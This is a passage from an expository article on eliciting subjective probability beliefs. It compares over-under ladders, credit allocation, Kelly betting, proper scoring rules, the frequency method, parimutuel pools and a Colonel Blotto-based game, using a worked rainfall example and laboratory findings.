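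*Eliciting subjective real-valued beliefs*, an article in *Experimental Economics*, finds points like these with price lists, in which players work down a list of offers. It then fills in the rest of the distribution by spreading probability evenly between neighbouring points, which adds the least extra information and lets the organiser estimate a mean. For Ana, in a 30-day month, the midpoint of the top range is 22.5 days and her estimated mean is 11.1 days.

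### Holding the value or the probability fixed

The methods so far are of two kinds. With an odds ladder, the questioner fixes a value, such as 9.5 days, and looks for the probability that the outcome falls below it. With a threshold search or an unequal penalty, the questioner fixes a probability, such as 50% or 25%, and looks for the corresponding value. In theory, both kinds recover points on the same cumulative probability curve.

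Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, tested the two approaches against each other. In one, people compared the uncertain quantity with a probability wheel whose setting stayed fixed while the value varied. In the other, the value stayed fixed and people looked for its probability. The fixed-value method did slightly but consistently better. Its answers were more accurate and more precise, with fewer contradictions among them. It was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

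Eyting and Schmidt's participants were quicker with fixed probabilities, which seems to conflict with this result. But those participants saw only the penalties, never the probabilities, while the other method made people type percentages. Abbas and his co-authors compared two tasks that both made people think about probabilities. Fixed values are probably the better choice when the player has to deal with a probability either way, but their advantage is too small to justify using them in place of a simpler question.

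### Answers that contradict each other

The chance of "over" cannot rise as the threshold rises. Suppose Ana gives "over" a 45% chance at 9.5 days and a 50% chance at 14.5. Subtraction then gives 10–14 days a probability of −5%, and trading at those prices would expose her to a Dutch book.

Contradictions like this need not mean that a player is confused, especially when the thresholds are close together. If each of her answers is typically off by 5 percentage points, independently of the others, the difference between two of them is typically off by about 7, since √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7. An error of that size is tolerable for a range she thinks is 40% likely, but it can easily make the implied probability of a 6% range negative. Doubling the number of thresholds therefore adds less information than it seems to.

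Some programs make contradictions impossible by allowing only one switch per list, as Abdellaoui and his co-authors did with their nine-row lists. This saves the subject time and gives the researchers clean data, but it also hides the difference between a player with a clear view and one who clicked at random, because both produce a single switch. One way to catch random clicking is to repeat a question, as Abdellaoui's team did with the median.

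An organiser can instead let people contradict themselves and treat their answers as noisy. Andersen and his co-authors estimate how likely a person is to take the worse of two bets, assuming that mistakes are rarer when the gap between the bets is larger. If people typed percentages, the organiser can fit a smooth curve as close as possible to all of them. Either way, the recovered beliefs depend partly on the organiser's choice of error model or curve.

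### The pull of the thresholds

The choice of thresholds can also influence a player's bets. For the number of rainy days in a month, thresholds of 4.5, 9.5 and 14.5 suggest that about 10 is typical, and a player who knows little about the climate may rely on that.

Eyting and Schmidt measured the effect by showing 45 new participants a screen with 225 dots and asking for the probability that the number of dots fell in each of four ranges. Some saw thresholds at 150, 200 and 250 dots, and others saw the same thresholds moved up by 50. The higher thresholds raised the mean of the reported distributions by about 40 dots. In other versions, halving the distance between the thresholds lowered the standard deviation of the distributions by about 11 dots, from about 14 for participants who saw the original thresholds.

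The method of calculation may account for part of this. The researchers put each range's probability at its midpoint, so they had to assume a width for the two open-ended ranges. If they gave these the same width as their neighbours, as they did elsewhere in the paper, a participant who was sure there were fewer than 150 dots would have had a calculated mean of 125 with the original thresholds and 175 with the higher ones, without changing her mind. Narrower ranges would likewise shrink the calculated spread.

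Even so, Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, reaches a similar conclusion using broader evidence from the laboratory, sports betting and official surveys of expected inflation. He finds that reported beliefs depend on an uninformative default that the design of the questions creates, and that paying people for honest answers does not remove the effect.

The pull can make forecasts better. In Eyting and Schmidt's main experiment, the true number of dots was always between 150 and 250, and the thresholds divided the possible values into equal segments. That may be why people who saw the thresholds beat the guessers at this task. An organiser who only wants good forecasts might welcome this, but it is a problem for one who wants to know what players believed before the game began.

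Randomly assigning players to different ladders shows how much the choice of thresholds shifts their answers. Suppose one group sees thresholds of 4.5, 9.5 and 14.5 days and another sees 9.5, 14.5 and 19.5. If the first group gives "over 9.5 days" an average of 50% and the second gives it 60%, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the ladder caused the 10-point difference.

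## Allocating credits across outcomes

An over-under ladder elicits a player's distribution one threshold at a time, while credit allocation elicits all of it at once. Ana has 100 credits to divide among her four ranges. Suppose she puts 10 on 0-4 days, 40 on 5-9, 30 on 10-14 and 20 on 15 or more. Some payout rules make it correct to read these credits as her probabilities in percent, but under another common rule, a player with those probabilities would give up a quarter of her expected return by dividing her credits this way.

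Ana plays alone here, and the organiser has fixed the payouts in advance. If she shared a prize with rivals, her payout would also depend on their bets.

### A fixed return per credit

Suppose the organiser pays 4 credits for every credit on the range that occurs and nothing for the others. This is the linear rule again, with credits in place of a stated probability. If Ana divides her credits to match her beliefs, she gets back 40, 160, 120 or 80 credits, depending on which range occurs. Her average return is 0.10 × 40 + 0.40 × 160 + 0.30 × 120 + 0.20 × 80 = 120. If she puts all 100 credits on 5-9 days, she has a 40% chance of getting 400, so her average return is 160.

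The same thing happens with any fixed returns. Let *p* be Ana's probability for a range and *o* the return per credit if the outcome falls in it. Each credit she puts there adds *p* × *o* to her average return, regardless of where she puts the others. A risk-neutral player therefore puts every credit on the range with the highest *p* × *o*. If two ranges tie for the highest, any split between them is equally good.

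When all the returns are equal, the range Ana bets on is the one she thinks most likely. If she puts 100 credits on 5-9 days, an observer can tell that she thinks it more likely than any of the other three ranges, but her probability for it could be anywhere from just over 25% to 100%.

When the returns differ between ranges, Ana may do best by putting all her credits on a range other than the one she thinks is most likely. Suppose the house pays 5 per credit on 0-4 days, 2 on 5-9, 5 on 10-14 and 10 on 15 or more. Her average returns per credit are 0.5, 0.8, 1.5 and 2.0, so she should put everything on 15 or more days, which she thinks is only 20% likely.

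A player who spreads her credits under a linear rule may have misunderstood the rule, or she may dislike risk. If each credit placed on the correct outcome returns 4, splitting 100 credits evenly across the four weather outcomes guarantees that she gets 100 back. A division of 10, 40, 30 and 20 therefore depends on her caution as well as her beliefs, and an observer cannot separate the two from the division alone.

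### Carrying the bankroll from round to round

Now suppose the game has many rounds, each on a new month, and Ana starts every round with whatever the last one returned. To keep the arithmetic simple, she has the same four probabilities each time and the return is 4 on every range.

If she always bets everything on 5-9 days, she has a 60% chance of permanently losing her whole bankroll in each round. Her chance of surviving ten rounds is about 1 in 9,500. If she does, she has about 105 million credits, so her average bankroll after ten rounds is still about 11,000.

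If she divides her credits in proportion to her beliefs, each round multiplies her bankroll by 0.4, 1.6, 1.2 or 0.8, depending on the outcome. In ten typical rounds, these outcomes occur once, four times, three times and twice, respectively, so 100 credits grow to about 290, an increase of about 11% a round.

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) proved that no other fixed division makes a gambler's money grow faster in the long run. His gambler receives advance news of results over an unreliable wire.

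Let *s* be the share of her bankroll that Ana puts on a range. After many rounds, if her probabilities are right, each range has occurred in a proportion *p* of them. Taking the logarithm of her bankroll's growth and dividing by the number of rounds gives the growth rate:

G = Σ *p* log(*s* × *o*) = Σ *p* log *s* + Σ *p* log *o*

Only the first sum depends on how she divides her credits. Moving a tiny share from one range to another changes G in proportion to the difference between the two ranges' values of *p*/*s*. From an even spread, *p*/*s* is 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 for 5-9 days and 0.10/0.25 = 0.4 for 0-4 days, so she gains by moving credits from 0-4 to 5-9. G is at its maximum only when *p*/*s* is the same for every range. Since the probabilities and the shares both add up to 1, that ratio must be 1, so each share equals her probability for that range.

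The allocation that maximizes long-run growth does not depend on the returns. Kelly remarks that his gambler "ignores the posted odds". At the uneven returns of 5, 2, 5 and 10, a risk-neutral player in a single round puts everything on 15 or more days, but a player who wants long-run growth still divides her credits 10, 40, 30 and 20.

This result holds only if the house takes no margin. If the return on every range falls from 4 to 3.6, Kelly's method has Ana keep 60 of her 100 credits and stake 23.3 on 5-9 days, 13.3 on 10-14, 3.3 on 15 or more and none on 0-4. The share she keeps is the probability of the range she leaves out divided by 1 minus the implied probabilities of the three she backs, or 10% / (1 − 3/3.6) = 60%. Each stake is her probability for that range minus the kept share divided by the return, so for 5-9 days it is 40% − 60%/3.6 = 23.3%.

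An observer who scaled her 40 staked credits up to 100 would estimate her probabilities as 58%, 33%, 8% and 0%. An observer who knew the rule would add 16.7 points to each of the three stakes and recover 40%, 30% and 20%, which leaves 10% for 0-4 days. Her small stake on 15 or more days loses money on average, because each credit returns an expected 0.20 × 3.6 = 0.72 credits, but it pays out in months when her other two bets lose.

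Ana's best allocation depends on her aims as well as the odds. Kelly imagines a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average return, as in the single-round game. A player whose credits carry over should also stake everything on that bet each round if the game has a fixed end and she wants the highest average final total. Proportional division is best for someone who cares about growth, and an organiser cannot assume that every player does.

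MacKay (2025) warns in *Who has the best probabilities?* that Kelly betting is risky for players who overestimate their edge. If all four ranges were equally likely, Ana's division would shrink her bankroll by about 11% in a typical round. MacKay describes a common precaution of betting only a fixed fraction of what Kelly's formula recommends. When each range returns four times the stake, holding back half the bankroll has the same effect as spreading that half evenly, so a careful Ana might divide her credits 17.5, 32.5, 27.5 and 22.5, which would make her look less sure than she is.

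MacKay also connects Kelly's game to the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If a player bets by Kelly's formula, the logarithm of the factor by which her bankroll changes in a round is her log score minus the bookmaker's. If there are 12 rainy days, Ana's bankroll is multiplied by 0.30/0.25 = 1.2, and log 1.2 = log 0.30 − log 0.25. An organiser can therefore get Kelly's division from a risk-neutral player in a single round by paying her the logarithm of her credits on the actual range. The log score is proper for the same reason that Kelly's division is best. A player with no credits on the actual range scores minus infinity, so organisers usually set a minimum for each range.

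### Quadratic payouts

The quadratic score also makes an honest division best in a single round, and its penalties are finite. A player's score is twice her share of credits on the range that contains the outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all her shares. The squares of Ana's honest shares are 0.01, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.30, so she scores 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 if the month has 5-9 rainy days.

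| Ana's division | 0-4 days | 5-9 days | 10-14 days | 15 or more | Her average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 10, 40, 30, 20 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Even: 25 on each | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All on 5-9 days | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.20 |

Zhang and Ding interpret this formula as the linear rule with a penalty added. If Ana slightly increases her share *s* on a range she gives probability *p*, her average score rises by 2*p* per unit of added share and falls by 2*s* through the squared penalty. These effects balance when her share equals her probability. Any other division lowers her average by the sum of the squared gaps between her shares and her probabilities. For the even spread, the gaps are 0.15, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05, which lower her average by 0.05.

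That loss is small. In *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014) multiplied the score by $25 and added $25, so a player could earn between $0 and $50. At those stakes Ana would average $32.50 for an honest division, $31.25 for an even one and $20 for going all in. The rule strongly discourages putting all the credits on one range, but Ana would gain only $1.25 on average by working out a careful forecast instead of dividing her credits evenly.

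Players do not need to follow the algebra. Harrison and colleagues briefly showed 126 students at Georgia State University a spinning cage of 100 red and white balls and asked what percentage were red. The students answered by allocating 100 tokens with ten sliders, one for each range of percentages, and the screen showed the payoffs. The instructions explained that a student who put all her tokens on one range would get $50 if the true percentage fell in that range and $0 if it lay just outside.

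The average of the students' distributions was about 96% of the true percentage, a gap that could be due to chance. In one session, though, one group's average was 25% when only 11% of the balls in the cage were red. The researchers attribute this to three students who seemed confused, one of whom had put every token between 81% and 100% and may have mistaken the colour. Without those three, the average was 16%. A group average close to the truth is only indirect evidence of honest reporting, because individual errors could cancel out.

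Gao and Rong (2026), in *Eliciting health beliefs*, used a simpler display with 254 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Each student divided 100 tokens between "yes" and "no" to predict whether a randomly chosen student in an earlier survey had reported catching flu. As the student moved a slider, a bar chart showed what each answer would pay. With 30 tokens on "yes", the chart would show $10.20 for "yes" and $18.20 for "no".

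The researchers estimated that students who had caught flu the previous season put others' chance of catching it about 25 percentage points higher. This suggests that the way students divided their credits carried information about their beliefs. Neither study compared its display with a plain one, so we can't tell how much the live payoffs helped.

The quadratic score does not reward near misses. If the month has 12 rainy days, a player with all her credits on 5-9 days scores −1, the same as one with all her credits on 0-4. An organiser who wants to reward closeness can score the cumulative shares instead. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) defines a strictly proper rule of this kind, the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast's cumulative curve and the step that represents the result.

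For Ana's three thresholds, this amounts to a quadratic penalty on each over-under bet. If there are 12 rainy days, the correct chances of being under 4.5, 9.5 and 14.5 are 0, 0 and 1. The player who backed 5-9 days gave chances of 0, 1 and 1, for a total penalty of 1. The player who backed 0-4 days gave 1, 1 and 1, for a total penalty of 2.

### One question under three payout rules

Palfrey and Wang (2007), in *On Eliciting Beliefs in Strategic Games*, tested whether people adjust their divisions to the payout rule as the theory predicts. First, 48 Princeton students played a two-player game in which each player picks green or red. The students then watched replays of seven pairs of players from an earlier experiment. After seeing a pair's first five rounds, each student forecast one player's choice in each of the next five by typing two whole numbers, one for green and one for red, that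 added up to 100.

A third of the students earned money under the linear rule, a third under the quadratic score and a third under the log score. Because the log score is unbounded, everyone had to keep both numbers between 10 and 90. The table shows the score for a 50% forecast and for a 90% forecast that proves right or wrong, followed by what the students did.

| Payout rule | 50% forecast | 90%, right | 90%, wrong | Forecasts at the 10% or 90% limit | Average distance from 50% |
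|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 33.2% | 19.4 points |
| Quadratic | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 19.6% | 16.4 points |
| Log | 0.69 | 0.95 | −0.04 | 2.5% | 10.2 points |

The linear rule produced the most all-or-nothing forecasts, as the theory predicts, but far fewer than the theory predicts for risk-neutral players. Such players should make an all-or-nothing forecast whenever they think one colour is even slightly more likely. Some students must have thought the two colours equally likely, and others may have been cautious or may not have worked out the best strategy.

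The forecasts under the linear rule were also inaccurate. When students gave green a 10% chance, it came up 53% of the time, and when they gave it about a 90% chance, it came up 37% of the time. Under both proper rules, green came up more often when the forecasts for it were higher, but only by about 3 percentage points for each 10-point rise in the forecast.

The quadratic rule did not prevent extreme forecasts either. A fifth of the forecasts made under it were at the limit, and when students using it gave green a 90% chance, green came up only 51% of the time. A proper rule rewards people for reporting what they believe, so overconfident people report extreme probabilities. Overconfidence cannot explain why the log rule produced so few extreme forecasts, since both groups of students came from the same pool.

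The two rules gave similar incentives. A 90% forecast scores higher on average than a 50% forecast if the player is more than 70% sure under the quadratic rule, or more than 73% sure under the log rule. Palfrey and Wang suggest that students may have avoided the limit under the log rule because a wrong forecast there meant a negative score. They add that this cannot explain why the log forecasts were closer to 50% throughout, and they offer no other explanation. Each rule's 560 forecasts came from only 16 students, so a few with extreme habits could have affected the figures.

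### Guessing counts

Another payout rule treats the credits on each outcome as a number of cases. Schlag and Tremewan (2020) call it the frequency method in *Simple Belief Elicitation*. The organiser takes a number of independent cases, and the player guesses how many will have each outcome. She wins a fixed prize if every count is exactly right and nothing otherwise.

Ana's town will have only one outcome next month, so suppose the organiser asks about ten towns, far enough apart for their weather to be unrelated. Ana has the same four probabilities for each town, and she gets ten tokens, one per town. Her best guess is 1 town with 0-4 rainy days, 4 with 5-9, 3 with 10-14 and 2 with 15 or more. This guess has a 3.5% chance of being exactly right. Moving a token from 5-9 days to 10-14 would cut that chance by a quarter, and putting all ten on 5-9 days would reduce it to about 1 in 9,500.

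There is only one prize to win, as in a spread bet with equal payouts, so an observer can infer bounds on Ana's probabilities from her guess without knowing her attitude to risk. Suppose she puts *b* of her *n* tokens on one of *k* ranges. If her guess is the best one, moving a single token cannot improve it, and Schlag and Tremewan prove that her probability for that range must then lie between *b*/(*n* + *k* − 1) and (*b* + 1)/(*n* + 1).

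| Rainy days | Ana's tokens | Lowest possible probability | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-4 | 1 | 7.7% | 18.2% |
| 5-9 | 4 | 30.8% | 45.5% |
| 10-14 | 3 | 23.1% | 36.4% |
| 15 or more | 2 | 15.4% | 27.3% |

More towns would narrow the bounds. With 100 towns and 40 tokens on 5-9 days, Ana's probability for that range would have to be between 38.8% and 40.6%. But her chance of winning would fall to roughly 1 in 800, so she would have little reason to think hard unless the prize were very large.

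A player may leave a range empty even if they think it is possible. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, gave each student 17 tokens, one for every other participant in the session. The students spread the tokens over 20 ranges of numbers to predict what the others had picked in a guessing game. If the payout required an exact match, a student could think a range had a probability of up to 1/18, or 5.6%, and still put no tokens on it.

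The easiest case has two outcomes. A player who guesses that 6 of 20 people will choose an option must believe that each person's chance of choosing it is between 6/21 and 7/21 (28.6% and 33.3%). Schlag and Tremewan show that no other payout rule for guessing a count guarantees narrower bounds. Asking for a count instead of an exact percentage loses little precision, since most people round percentages to the nearest five anyway.

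They tested the method against one by the economist Edi Karni, in which the player states a percentage and the computer draws a random number from 0 to 100. If the number is below her percentage, she wins the prize only if the event happens. If it is above, her chance of winning it is the number drawn, as a percentage. Ana thinks 5-9 days has a 40% chance. She would lose by exaggerating this to 60%, because a draw of 50 would then give her a 40% chance of the prize instead of 50%.

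An organiser can attach a similar payout to a credit allocation without changing the question people see. The online example *Eliciting a Distribution* asks people to divide 100 points among ranges of quiz scores. The computer then picks one range at random and uses the points on it to fill in a list of choices between two options, and one of those choices counts for payment.

Schlag and Tremewan asked 84 participants per method to estimate how many others had chosen the riskier option in a game, where that option paid only if a partner chose it too. Including the instructions, the frequency method took an average of 56 seconds and Karni's took 162. Participants also reported understanding the frequency method better. In Karni's method, 27% of people answered exactly 50%, and those people tended to do worse on a short reasoning test. Only 5% of people using the frequency method gave the equivalent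 answer, 10 out of 20. The two methods were about equally accurate.

The bounds hold only if the player treats the cases as independent, which is a demanding condition. A player might think it equally likely that almost everyone or almost no one in the room will take the riskier option. She would put the chance for any one person at 50%, but her best guess for the total would be about 2 or 18 people, not 10. Beliefs like hers may explain some of the shortage of middle answers.

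The same problem affects the researchers' second task. Participants knew that one urn held nine purple balls and one green, and another held the reverse. They saw one ball from an urn chosen at random and guessed how many of 20 further draws from that urn would match it. The best guess is 18, which has a 26% chance of being correct, compared with 17% for 17. Schlag and Tremewan give 17, which would be the best guess if the draws were independent and each had an 82% chance of matching. But all 20 draws come from the same urn, which probably has nine balls of the matching colour, and 18 matches is the most likely count for that urn.

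### How the ranges shape the division

The number and boundaries of the ranges in a credit allocation influence the answers, as thresholds do in over-under bets. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) gives an example using the S&P 500 share index. One group judges the chances that the index will end the year below or above 7,000. Another judges the chances of three ranges: below 6,500, 6,500 to 7,000, and above 7,000. Past experiments suggest that the first group will give "above 7,000" a much higher probability, although it is the same event in both questions.

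Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, think this happens because people start by giving every listed range the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know, so their answers stay too close to equal shares.

Suppose a player with Ana's beliefs gives 70% weight to them and 30% to an even split across the ranges. She thinks 10 or more rainy days are 50% likely. If that outcome is one of three ranges, she puts 35 + 10 = 45 credits on it. If the organiser divides it in two, as in Ana's four ranges, she puts a total of 50 credits on it, and if the organiser divides it into four, making six ranges in all, she puts 55.

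The pull also affects questions with a known right answer. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) paid people for accurate beliefs about coin flips. The chance of exactly 5 heads in 10 flips is 24.6%. In their first experiment, the average answer was 20% when people filled in all 11 possible results separately, 28% with five categories, 36% with three and 39% with two. In the second experiment, the average rose only from 28% to 34%. The payments were weak, but the same people gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the same question.

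Shifting or narrowing the ranges also changes inflation forecasts, as it changed the dot estimates in Eyting and Schmidt's experiment. In large experiments in the United States and Germany, Becker, Duersch and Eife found that the average forecast could move by several percentage points, a large change for inflation (*Measuring inflation expectations*).

The wording of a question can change which outcomes people consider. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated a well-known set of studies on this effect with 603 Americans. They found the effect in most of the probability questions, though it was weaker than in the original studies. They found no consistent sign of it when people chose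 between a safer and a riskier option, so the evidence for the effect is weaker for bets than for stated probabilities.

A tendency to spread credits equally distorts the results less if the organiser uses past records to choose ranges that are about equally likely. Benjamin and colleagues used five roughly equally likely ranges for 1,000 coin flips, with true probabilities between 18% and 21.5%. Their participants overestimated the two outer ranges, giving them 26% and 27%, which a tendency towards equal shares cannot explain.

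The disadvantage is that an informed player may then be hard to distinguish from one who made no effort. If the organiser used the four nearly equally likely ranges that the threshold search found for Ana (0-6, 7-9, 10-13 and 14 or more days), her honest division would be almost identical to that of someone who put 25 credits on each without thinking about the weather.

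## Credit games in which players share a pool

In a pool game, the players who backed the outcome that occurs share the credits or a prize. Ana's best bet may depend on her rivals' bets as well as the weather, which makes it harder to infer her beliefs from how she allocates her credits.

### How the players set the odds

Racetracks run the best-known game of this kind, the parimutuel pool. All the stakes go into one pot, and the players who backed the winner divide it in proportion to their stakes. The operator usually keeps a cut, which this example ignores.

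Other players have staked 1,000 credits on different ranges for next month's rainfall. Each credit on the winning range returns the whole pool divided by the credits on that range.

| Rainy days | Others' credits | Return per credit | Ana's probability | Ana's average return per credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-4 | 100 | 10.00 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 5-9 | 500 | 2.00 | 40% | 0.80 |
| 10-14 | 300 | 3.33 | 30% | 1.00 |
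| 15 or more | 100 | 10.00 | 20% | 2.00 |

If Ana's stake is too small to change the odds, her payoff follows the linear rule, with returns that the crowd has set. She should put all her credits on 15 or more days, because she thinks that range is 20% likely and the crowd has put only 10% of its credits there.

A larger stake worsens Ana's odds. If she puts 100 credits on 15 or more days, the pool grows to 1,100 credits, with 200 on that range. The return on each winning credit falls to 5.5, and her average return falls to 1.1 per credit staked. If someone else then adds 200 credits to the same range, the return falls to 3.25 and her average to 0.65, so she now expects to lose.

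In a shared pool, a player has to guess the final totals before she bets. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) gives the condition for betting in a pool with two outcomes. A player with probability *p* for "over" should back it if *p*/(1 − *p*) exceeds the ratio of the credits on "over" to the credits on "under", with her own stake added to both. Two players with the same belief may bet on opposite sides if they expect different totals.

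### Why the shares differ from the average belief

The final shares of the pool contain information about what the players think, but they need not equal the average of the players' probabilities. If 500 of the 1,000 credits are on 5-9 days, for example, the players' average probability for that range may not be 50%.

Suppose 100 players each stake 1 credit on whether next month will have over or under 9.5 rainy days. Eighty of them think "over" is 60% likely and twenty think it is 10% likely, so the average belief is 50%. If fewer than 60 credits are on "over", a winning credit returns more than 1.67, so all eighty want to back it. If more than 60 credits are on it, even the eighty expect to lose by backing it, and some would do better to switch. The pool therefore settles with 60% of the credits on "over", 10 points above the average belief. If the other twenty players had thought "over"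 was 40% likely, the average belief would have been 56%, but the pool would still have settled at 60%.

Pools also work badly when everybody agrees, as Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008) point out in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*. If all 100 players think "over" is 90% likely and all back it, they only get their own credits back when it wins. The shares match their belief only if 10% of the credits go on "under", so some players have to bet on the side they think will lose. At those odds, bets on either side break even on average, and any operator's cut would turn both into losing bets.

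A well-informed player has a reason to wait until the last moment to bet, so that nobody can copy her and worsen her odds. She might also place a misleading bet early. *Parimutuel betting markets as information aggregation devices* (Plott, Wit and Yang, 2003) reports that bluffing and waiting reduced the amount of private information that reached the odds in laboratory pools. In the simpler setting, the best model was one in which players infer other people's information from the odds. In the more complex setting, models in which players used only their own private information were more accurate.

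### Selling tickets inside Intel

An organiser can discourage players from betting late. *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation* (Gillen, Plott and Shum, 2017) reports a long-running test of a modified pool at the chipmaker Intel, which wanted to forecast its sales. Participants bought tickets and placed them on possible outcomes, and the organisers turned the bets into a probability distribution. Peeters and Wolk (2019), in *Elicitation of expectations using Colonel Blotto*, explain that tickets cost more the later participants bought them.

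The resulting distributions were very accurate, especially over short horizons and for direct sales, and often beat Intel's internal forecast. An earlier version of the paper, *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* (2014), reports that they did so 59% of the time. Two equally good forecasts would each win about half the time, so this is a useful but modest advantage.

Peeters and Wolk add that the test cannot show where the advantage came from. The pool may have combined people's information well, or the participants may have known things that the official forecast left out.

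### Splitting a fixed prize between two players

Even when delay is charged for, players still have to guess what others will do. Peeters and Wolk designed a two-player game in which each player does best by playing honestly if the other does too. It is a variant of Colonel Blotto, a standard game theory problem in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields.

Each player divides 100 credits among the ranges without seeing the other's division. The organiser puts up a fixed prize, and the players split it in proportion to their credits on the range that occurs. If Ana has *a* credits on that range and her rival has *b*, Ana gets *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the prize.

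Suppose the rival has the same beliefs as Ana and honestly plays 10, 40, 30 and 20. If Ana does the same, she gets half the prize whatever the weather. If she puts all 100 credits on 5-9 days, she gets 100/140, or 71%, of the prize when that range occurs and nothing otherwise, so her average is 0.40 × 71% = 29%. If she spreads her credits evenly, she averages 47%.

Peeters and Wolk's theorem covers games with three or more possible outcomes, each less than 50% likely, in which both players know the true probabilities. Such a game has exactly one equilibrium (a pair of divisions from which neither player can gain by changing only her own), in which both players divide their credits in proportion to the probabilities.

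The proof starts by ruling out empty ranges. If both players left a range empty, either could move a credit there and win the whole prize if the outcome fell in that range. If only one left it empty, the other could still win the whole prize there with fewer credits, and would use the rest elsewhere.

Adding a small amount to one range raises Ana's average share at a rate of *p* × *b*/(*a* + *b*)², where *p* is the probability of that range. At her best division this rate must be the same for every range, or she would move credits to a range with a higher rate. The rival's rate is *p* × *a*/(*a* + *b*)², and it must also be the same for every range. Dividing one rate by the other shows that *a*/*b* is the same everywhere. Each player has 100 credits, so *a* must equal *b*. Ana's rate then simplifies to *p*/(4*a*), which is the same for every range only if her credits are proportional to the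 probabilities.

Honest play against an honest rival is also safe, because Ana gets half the prize in every outcome. If she is cautious, she has no reason to depart from it, whereas the quadratic score gives her a reason to spread her credits more evenly.

The premise that both players know the true probabilities is essential, but it is also the least likely to hold when an organiser needs a forecast. Suppose Ana knows that her rival expects a dry month and will play 40, 30, 20 and 10. Her best reply is about 3, 44, 33 and 20. She puts so few credits on 0-4 days because her rival has 40 there and she thinks that range has only a 10% chance. An observer would wrongly conclude that she gave it a 3% chance. The distortion raises her average share only from 56.2% to 56.5%.

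The distortion is worthwhile against a more careless rival. If he puts everything on 5-9 days, Ana needs only one credit on each other range to win the whole prize if that range is correct. In whole credits, her best reply is 1, 97, 1 and 1, which earns her 80% of the prize on average, compared with 71% for an honest division. Someone who saw only her credits would think she was almost certain of 5-9 days.

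Peeters and Wolk also studied a winner-takes-all version, in which the player with more credits on the actual range gets the whole prize and ties split it. An honest division is easy to beat in this version. If Ana always played 10, 40, 30 and 20, a rival could play 0, 43, 33 and 24 and win 90% of the time. Any fixed division can be beaten this way, so in equilibrium both players vary theirs at random. Ana might put anything from 0 to 80 credits on 5-9 days, with every amount equally likely, for an average of 40. Her average over many games would then match her beliefs, but you could infer little about them from a single division.

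### What pairs of players did in the laboratory

Peeters and Wolk tested both versions on 240 people at Maastricht University. In each of twenty rounds, a player divided 100 credits among eleven ranges. A computer started a value at zero and moved it up or down at random, step by step, until it crossed 2.5 or −2.5 or 100 steps had passed. Ten of the ranges covered the stopping times in blocks of ten steps, with probabilities between 1% and 10%. The last range, with a probability of 33%, covered the case where the value crossed neither limit.

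Half the players saw these probabilities, and the other half had to learn them by watching the process run. In each half, 48 people played in pairs for a shared prize, 48 played in pairs for a winner-takes-all prize, and 24 played alone under the quadratic score. Pairs stayed together for all twenty rounds. The prize was 200 points a round, and the researchers scaled the quadratic score so that an honest player who knew the probabilities would average 100 points, the same as an honest player in a pair. They did not tell any player that honest play was best.

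The researchers averaged the two divisions in each pair, and grouped the solo players into random pairs to make the comparison fair. They then measured how far each average was from the true probabilities using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

| Payment rule | Players who saw the probabilities | Players who had to learn them | Last ten rounds of learning |
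|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prize | 0.152 | 0.297 | 0.273 |
| Winner takes all | 0.221 | 0.313 | 0.309 |
| Quadratic score, playing alone | 0.237 | 0.291 | 0.262 |

When players knew the probabilities, the shared prize did clearly better than the other two rules, whose results were too close to tell apart. No rule led players to match the probabilities exactly. Spreading credits as evenly as possible over the eleven ranges would have given a distance of about 0.26, and players under the quadratic score did only slightly better than that, even though they knew the probabilities.

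Small mistakes reduce earnings very little, which may explain part of this. Peeters and Wolk calculate that moving one credit away from the best division lowers a player's average by 0.017 points under the quadratic score. Under the shared prize, moving a credit between two 10% ranges lowers it by about 0.05 points, and taking the only credit off the 1% range lowers it by about half a point, the largest loss. The shared prize therefore gives players a stronger reason to be exact, but the losses under both rules are tiny beside average earnings of 100 points a round.

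Caution is a less convincing explanation for the quadratic score's poor results. A cautious player who knows the probabilities should pick a safe division of credits and stick to it, but the solo players changed theirs more from round to round than the players who shared a prize did.

When players had to learn the probabilities, the advantage of the shared prize disappeared. The three rules did not differ significantly over all twenty rounds, but in the last ten both the shared prize and the quadratic score beat winner-takes-all. Peeters and Wolk also averaged each pair's divisions over the rounds to cancel out random changes. The quadratic score was then slightly ahead of the shared prize (0.253 against 0.278, where lower is better), a borderline significant difference.

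After the last round, the researchers asked players for their beliefs directly and paid them for accuracy. Among players who had to learn the probabilities, the average distance between these answers and the credits they had placed in the last ten rounds was 0.159 under the quadratic score, 0.241 under the shared prize and 0.332 under winner-takes-all. An organiser who only needs a group forecast could use either the shared prize or the quadratic score, but the quadratic score is better for finding out what each person thinks.

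Wolk and Peeters (2022) registered a follow-up, *Using the Blotto game to measure beliefs*, which applies the shared prize to expectations about the ultimatum game. In that game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Blotto players would forecast what people do in the ultimatum game and also what people believe others will do, which is much harder to check.

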